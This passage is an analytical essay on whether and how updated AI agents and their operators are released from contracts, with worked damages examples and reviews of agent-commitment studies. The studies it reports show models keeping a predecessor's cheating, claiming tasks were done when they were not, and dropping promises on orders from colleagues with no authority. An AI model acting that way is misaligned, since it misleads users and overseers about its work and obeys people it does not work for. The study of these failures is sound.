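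Maritime law has long allowed a court to arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim, even if the owner is abroad or hidden behind several companies. Leibo and colleagues suggest that a court could similarly seize an agent's money or "arrest" its software. The comparison works well for updates, since replacing a ship's engine and crew does not clear the claims against it. But it is a poor fit for copying, because there is only one ship, and it is usually worth something, whereas an agent may have a hundred copies on servers in different countries. Seizing one copy might not stop the others or raise enough to pay for the towels, so the textile company would still need to find the agent's money.

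## When an updated AI agent should be released

Present law does not release a principal from its commitments when its AI agent changes, and few people have written about whether it should. An article by the legal scholar John Linarelli, reviewed in Jotwell, is about how contract law might adapt if one party were an artificial general intelligence. Linarelli starts with whether a system can make promises, which comes before any question of release.

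Two engineering papers consider how changing an agent affects its existing agreements. *Collaboration Contracts for Cross-Organizational Industrial Agents* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes software for firms whose agents buy from and ship to one another. It treats replacing an agent as an internal matter that does not amend the agreement. *Anumati* (Kadaboina, 2026) covers agents that accept another service's terms of use. If such an agent's model, tools or instructions change, its earlier acceptance becomes stale, and the new version must accept the terms again before doing anything more, because "the reasoning entity that consented may not be the reasoning entity that acts".

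That sounds like the theory of the changed self, but Kadaboina draws a modest conclusion from it. The old records stay tied to the principal, so neither design cancels what the principal already owes. Nobody seems to have applied each of the reasons for releasing people to updates. Doing so means arguing by analogy, and courts might see the analogies differently.

### Which reasons carry over

Poor judgement at the time of signing is a reason for release that applies only in part to AI agents. An early version of an agent may be as easy to fool as a fourteen-year-old, and a seller who exploits that deserves no more sympathy than an adult who exploits a child. But unlike a minor, who cannot choose to be older, a firm can choose its agent's model, test it first and cap its spending. A seller also cannot check an agent's reliability the way a shop can check a teenager's age, so a general right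 to cancel would often put the loss on sellers who could not have foreseen it. There is still a case for release when the seller knew about the flaw.

Weak self-control matters less, because a firm can restrain its agent more easily than people can restrain themselves. The firm can require a manager's approval for any order above $5,000, or hold each order for an hour before sending it. A short cancellation period might still suit consumers who use shopping agents, since a seller who has not shipped anything loses little. But the period would start at the purchase, regardless of any update to the agent.

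The freedom to revise one's life applies only to someone who has a life to plan. As far as anyone knows, an AI purchasing agent has no plans that a supply contract could frustrate, though its principal may. If a woman's AI agent signs her up for two years of teaching, no court should order her to teach, whether or not anyone has updated the agent.

If some AI systems turn out to have interests, this reason would apply to them too. A system tied for ten years to a project it had come to reject might have a claim like an employee's. But a missionary who loses their faith does so through their own experience, while a developer can retrain a system to want something else. It would be odd to call that retraining an exercise of the system's freedom, and it might wrong the system more than the contract did.

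Concern about domination can also justify protecting the agent only if the agent has interests. Justice Jackson wanted workers to be free to leave so that employers would treat them better, but a model without interests can't be treated well or badly. Among the people involved, the concern counts against release. The operator can change the agent whenever it likes and the seller cannot, so release on update would give more power to the operator, who already has more.

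The case for insurance does not depend on the agent's interests, because the firm itself can suffer a misfortune, such as a developer withdrawing a model that a small business relies on. But the seller is a poor insurer, since it did not choose the developer and may have only a few customers over whom to spread the loss. The firm could buy insurance or ask the developer to bear the risk, though it may not get much from the developer. *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues, 2026) reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's 2025 business terms capped liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions.

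The case for reorganising companies applies unchanged to AI agents, because it depends on what the creditors would recover and not on which model runs the business. The theory of the changed self fails because it explained the human cases badly and would work even worse for software, where an operator could easily produce a new self by rewriting the agent's instructions.

The most useful precedent may be *Winstar*, in which Congress kept its freedom to change the rules on thrifts' reserves but the government was liable for breaching its contracts with them. Operators likewise need to be free to correct a bad model, and a firm should not have to keep a dangerous version running to honour a purchase order. The precedent supports releasing the operator from performance, but not from paying for the counterparty's loss.

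### A supply contract after an update

Suppose an agent commits its firm to twelve monthly orders of packaging at $10,000 each. After three orders, the firm replaces the model and stops buying. The seller can resell each remaining order for only $8,000, so it loses $2,000 on each of the nine, or $18,000 in total.

If the firm merely switched to a better model, it should owe the whole $18,000, but no court should make it accept the packaging or bring back the old model. Leaving is then worthwhile only if it saves the firm more than $18,000. If the new model finds equally good packaging at $7,500, the firm saves $22,500 over nine months and is $4,500 ahead after paying the seller. If the best price elsewhere is $8,500, the firm saves only $13,500 and would do better to keep the contract.

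Now suppose the old model had a defect that made it accept any price a seller called "final". The seller knew this from earlier deals and quoted $10,000 for packaging that everyone else bought for $8,000. The firm should be able to cancel the remaining orders and owe nothing, because the $18,000 is the profit the seller hoped to make from the defect. The firm should also get back the $6,000 it overpaid on the first three orders. It should still pay $8,000 for each shipment it has used, much as a minor pays the reasonable value of necessaries.

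This release does not depend on the update, because the firm would have the same right if it had kept the faulty model and discovered what the seller was doing. It should lose that right if it keeps ordering for months after finding out, and its case is weaker if it knew about the defect from the start and left the model running. If the seller knew nothing, the firm should pay the $18,000 and try to recover it from the developer. If the developer's liability is capped at twelve months' fees, a firm that pays $200 a month for its agent could recover at most $2,400.

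The buyer might instead be an A-corp, the kind of AI-run company that Arbel and colleagues propose. If it has only $12,000, it still owes the $18,000, whichever model manages it. If the seller is the only creditor, it gets the $12,000, less any costs, and loses the other $6,000. If the company also owes a data provider $6,000, the two creditors share the money in proportion to what each is owed, and the seller gets $9,000.

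A failed company that was run by an AI model has no more claim than any other company to the discharge that individuals receive. The model owes nothing and can be used elsewhere. The owners should have to cover the company's unpaid debts only on the usual grounds, such as having given it far too little money. Agreeing to buy $120,000 of goods with $12,000 in the bank might meet that test, but $12,000 may be enough for a company that resells each shipment before the next arrives. The law on such entities is unsettled. *Bankrupt Crypto Organizations* (2026), an article on the bankruptcy of online organisations that rely on software for much of their governance, calls the subject "uncharted legal territory".

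An update may also be meant to stop the agent from doing something the contract requires. Suppose the seller took $500 off its usual price of $10,500 because the old agent promised to post a glowing review of every shipment before anyone had opened it. The firm then updates the agent to stop it from writing false reviews. The firm should not have to post the reviews or pay damages for not posting them, because courts generally refuse to enforce promises to deceive the public. But it should still buy the packaging, because the release covers only the term about reviews.

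The firm would then keep a discount it no longer earns, worth $4,500 over nine orders. That is a windfall, but a seller that could reclaim the money would risk nothing by paying for fake reviews. The outcome should be different if the promise was lawful and the firm merely regrets it. If the old agent had agreed to recommend the seller honestly once a month, and the firm now bans all endorsements, the firm should be free to stop the recommendations but should give up the $4,500.

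This distinction has to rest on an outside standard, such as the law on deceptive advertising. If the firm's own description of the update were enough, the firm could call any term it disliked misconduct that the update was meant to correct.

The firm also can't assume that the update has worked. *Measuring AI Agents as Teammates with Collaborative Intelligence* (2026) describes tests in which a weaker model first did something wrong, such as cheating on a coding test or writing a false record. A leading model then took over the session and was supposed to repair the work and tell the team. The leading models passed 81 percent of these takeovers, compared with 97 percent when they did the same tasks from the start. In many cases the new model noticed the cheating and called it wrong, but kept it. After an update, the firm should therefore check whether its agent is still posting the reviews.

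### When operators choose their updates

The strongest objection to releasing an AI agent from its commitments when it is updated is that its operator decides when to update it. If an update cancelled the packaging contract without penalty, the firm would update its agent whenever packaging prices fell.

Suppose the market price for the last nine orders is equally likely to be $8,000 or $12,000. If it falls, the firm updates and the seller gets $8,000 an order. If it rises, the firm keeps the contract and the seller gets only $10,000. The seller's average is $9,000. To bring the average back to $10,000, the seller would have to charge $12,000 under the contract. The firm never has to pay more than that on the open market, so the contract would be worth nothing to it.

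Updates are also much easier to arrange than a bankruptcy, since an operator can update an agent by adding a sentence to its instructions. Even a firm that doesn't intend to escape its commitments will tend to end up with versions that drop expensive contracts if it always keeps whichever version spends the least. Courts could ask why the firm updated the agent, but most updates have several purposes and the firm holds nearly all the evidence.

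One solution is to release an updated agent from its commitments only after events that its operator does not control, such as a regulator's order to withdraw the model. The system that Wang and colleagues designed can enforce clauses of this type, such as one that allows two extra days for delivery after a transport disruption. The software checks that an approved source has confirmed the event, that the right party is using the clause, and that this party has not used it too many times.

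Requiring an outside trigger stops the firm from inventing an excuse, but it does not justify making the seller lose $18,000. A firm whose model a regulator has banned can still order packaging by email, so it is in a much better position than a builder whose site is quicksand. An outside event justifies release without payment only if it makes the promised act itself impossible or harmful.

Requiring payment in place of performance answers the objection better. If the market price falls to $8,000, the firm saves $18,000 by buying elsewhere but owes the seller $18,000, so it has no reason to update its agent merely to escape the contract. But this works only if the seller can collect. If a lawsuit would cost the seller $7,000, the firm can offer $11,000, and the seller may as well accept.

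Collecting on a broken promise would be easier if the provider had set money aside in advance. Hua and colleagues built a system in which an agent's provider registers a promise on a blockchain, a shared record that is very hard to alter, and deposits money to back it. The provider cannot change the promise or the payout after registration, so replacing the model should not affect either. A user who spots a violation files a claim with a small bond. The provider then has three days to send its records to an independent verifier, and if it sends nothing, the user wins.

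In tests on three sets of agent tasks, the system detected violations in 63.6 percent of the runs that contained any. The detection rate rose to 79.8 percent when the agents recorded permissions and other key facts in a structured form. The false-positive rate was about 7 percent in both cases. All five example rules forbid an action, such as paying an unapproved merchant, so the packaging contract would need a new kind of rule to detect a missing order.

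The packaging firm could deposit $24,000 at the start and withdraw $2,000 after each order. That would cover the seller as long as the resale price stayed at $8,000 or more. The deposit would average about $13,000, which at 6 percent interest would cost the firm $780 over the year. A company with only $12,000 could not make the deposit, and the seller would find that out before signing.

Reserves can run out, however. Hua and colleagues require an initial deposit large enough for one payout, and they fund claims in the order users file them. That may work when failures are scattered, but a provider can update every copy of an agent at once. One bad update could produce hundreds of claims in a day, and most claimants would have to wait for the provider to add money. *Quantifying Trust* (2026) proposes adding optional underwriting to the provider's collateral, and compares the arrangement with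 the performance bonds used in government contracting. An underwriter could cover a shortfall, and would have good reason to charge more to operators whose updates keep breaking contracts.

Notice can reduce the seller's loss. If it gave the seller time to find buyers at $9,000, the seller would lose $9,000 instead of $18,000. But notice does not compensate the seller for the remaining loss. If notice alone released the firm, the firm could leave a twelve-month contract at any time, which the seller did not agree to.

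The seller may also be unable to trust the notice. In Kadaboina's design, each acceptance of terms carries a fingerprint computed from the agent's model, tools and settings, so a change to any of these can be detected. But the agent's own side reports the fingerprint, and the other side cannot verify it. People may also ignore notices. Kadaboina once built a system that required a technology company's customers to accept each new version of its terms, and the median customer spent less than four seconds on the screen.

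Whether anyone can impose these safeguards depends on where the agents interact. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a report for the Australian government, distinguishes shared platforms with agreed rules from open networks with no central authority. A marketplace could refuse to admit agents without reserves. On an open network, each seller would have to negotiate for reserves, and a small seller might not succeed.

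### Agents that lose track of their promises

The packaging firm could also break its contract by accident if the new model does not know about the nine remaining orders. Wang and colleagues try to prevent this by having the system, not the agent, list every outstanding obligation. Before an amended agreement takes effect, someone must mark each item as continued, performed, excused, waived or broken. Agents can easily overlook an obligation that is not yet due, such as a duty to pay once goods pass inspection. In test cases designed to expose such mistakes, the outcome was correct 74 percent of the time with this check and 32 percent without it. *HGC* (2026) proposes a similar safeguard for organisations that switch agent providers. The organisation itself keeps the record of what it approved, what has happened and what remains unfinished.

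An agent may have a fact on record and still fail to use it. In *Identity Is More Than Recall*, Zhao and Zhao (2026) gave agents a written identity that included their lineage, values and lasting commitments. The agents named their immediate predecessor in all 48 trials when asked directly, but in only one when asked to describe themselves and where they came from. This result concerns lineage rather than contracts, and the wording of the question made a large difference. The study also compared separate installations rather than following one agent through a change of model, so it cannot show how often an updated agent would place the fourth order.

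An agent also needs to know who can cancel a promise. *Who May Release an Agent's Promise?* (Wei, Shen and colleagues, October 2026) tested this with 1,440 scripted episodes in a workplace chat channel. In a typical episode, Alice asks a shared AI assistant to book a room once an agenda is final, and the assistant promises to. Then Alice, a colleague she has put in charge, another colleague, her manager or a bot tries to cancel. The message may be a direct cancellation, a hint, a second-hand report or a statement that the room is closed. In some episodes, Alice cancels and a colleague then tells the assistant to go ahead after all.

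The researchers counted a cancellation as valid only if it came from Alice or from someone authorised by her or the operator's policy, so her manager's rank alone was not enough. They tested four open-weight models and two from OpenAI. They used some episodes to develop the test and reported results for the other 1,080.

Smaller models often carried out promises that Alice had cancelled. Qwen3.5-9B did so in 69 percent of runs in which she cancelled directly, sometimes after replying that it understood. Larger models tended to drop promises that were still in force. When a colleague with no authority told them to cancel, Qwen3.8-27B dropped the promise in 89 percent of runs and GPT-6.1 Sol in 83 percent, mostly without asking anyone.

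Wei and colleagues then tried two remedies. One was to give the assistant a paragraph of written policy on who could cancel a request. The other was to have it keep a ledger of each promise, the person it was for and any change in its status. The table shows the percentage of runs that each model handled correctly, including telling Alice about a cancellation when necessary.

| Model | Neither | Policy only | Ledger only | Both |
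|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 32 | 44 | 33 | 48 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 35 | 63 | 39 | 73 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 36 | 59 | 35 | 67 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 25 | 35 | 27 | 40 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 29 | 49 | 43 | 83 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 50 | 81 | Not tested | Not tested |

With the ledger alone, models were less likely to carry out promises that had been validly cancelled, but more likely to drop promises whose cancellation was invalid. Qwen3.5-9B carried out promises after a valid cancellation in 67 percent of runs without the ledger and 6 percent with it. But the models recorded invalid cancellations as valid in 42 to 85 percent of runs, and often acted on those entries. Adding the policy reduced these false entries. All five models given both the ledger and the policy did better than with the policy alone, though only GPT-6 Luna's improvement was clearly larger than the statistical uncertainty.

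Nobody updated an assistant during these episodes. But the researchers wrote the assistant's promise in advance, so each model had to deal with a promise it had not worded, as a new version does after an update. The study suggests that a new version needs a record of what its principal owes and a rule about who can change that record. But the channels were artificial, and most models ran without extended reasoning, which made the smaller ones less likely to carry out cancelled promises.

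The rule about who can cancel also needs to be stricter for promises to outsiders. Wei and colleagues allow the operator's policy to let other people release the assistant, which is reasonable within a team. But if the packaging firm could release itself from the seller's contract through its own policy, it could again escape without paying. A manager at the firm can tell the agent to stop ordering, but only the seller can forgive the $18,000.

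Some agents make promises they never had the means to keep. In *Empty Commitments* (October 2026), Tang, Shen and colleagues studied assistants that say "I'll remind you tomorrow" although they cannot run again until the user writes to them. They wrote or collected 293 requests for reminders, monitoring, callbacks and similar services, and tested the assistants on them in five setups: no tools, basic tools such as a clock, and basic tools plus either a scheduler, a lasting memory or a way to refer requests to human staff.

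When four fairly small open-weight models had no tools and no information about their limits, they made a promise they could not keep in 37.2 percent of responses and falsely said that they had already done the task in another 8.7 percent, for a total failure rate of 45.9 percent. GPT-6.1 Sol's rate was lower, at 4.4 percent, mostly because it admitted what it could not do. The automated checker tended to overcount failures, but the smaller models' rate was still at least 31.5 percent after correcting for every likely false alarm. GPT-6.1 Sol also judged the responses, including its own.

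Tang and colleagues tested three remedies on the smaller models. Telling the models about their limits reduced failures to 25.0 percent when they had no tools, but made no difference when they had a scheduler. Stricter instructions cut failures by 40.6 percentage points without tools, but with a scheduler they also caused an 8.8-point rise in refusals of reminders that the models could have set. Checking each reply and rewriting the bad ones cut failures by 42.5 points without tools and raised those refusals by only 0.8 points with a scheduler. Rewriting made the replies honest but did not make the models use the scheduler.

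An operator should not be able to plead impossibility when its agent makes a promise it lacks the tools to keep. The operator decides which tools the agent has and can check a reply before sending it, while the user usually cannot see the tools. An update can also remove a tool that the agent needs to keep an earlier promise. If the packaging firm's old agent used a scheduler to place each monthly order and the new version has none, the orders will stop. The firm removed the scheduler, so it should pay the seller's $18,000.
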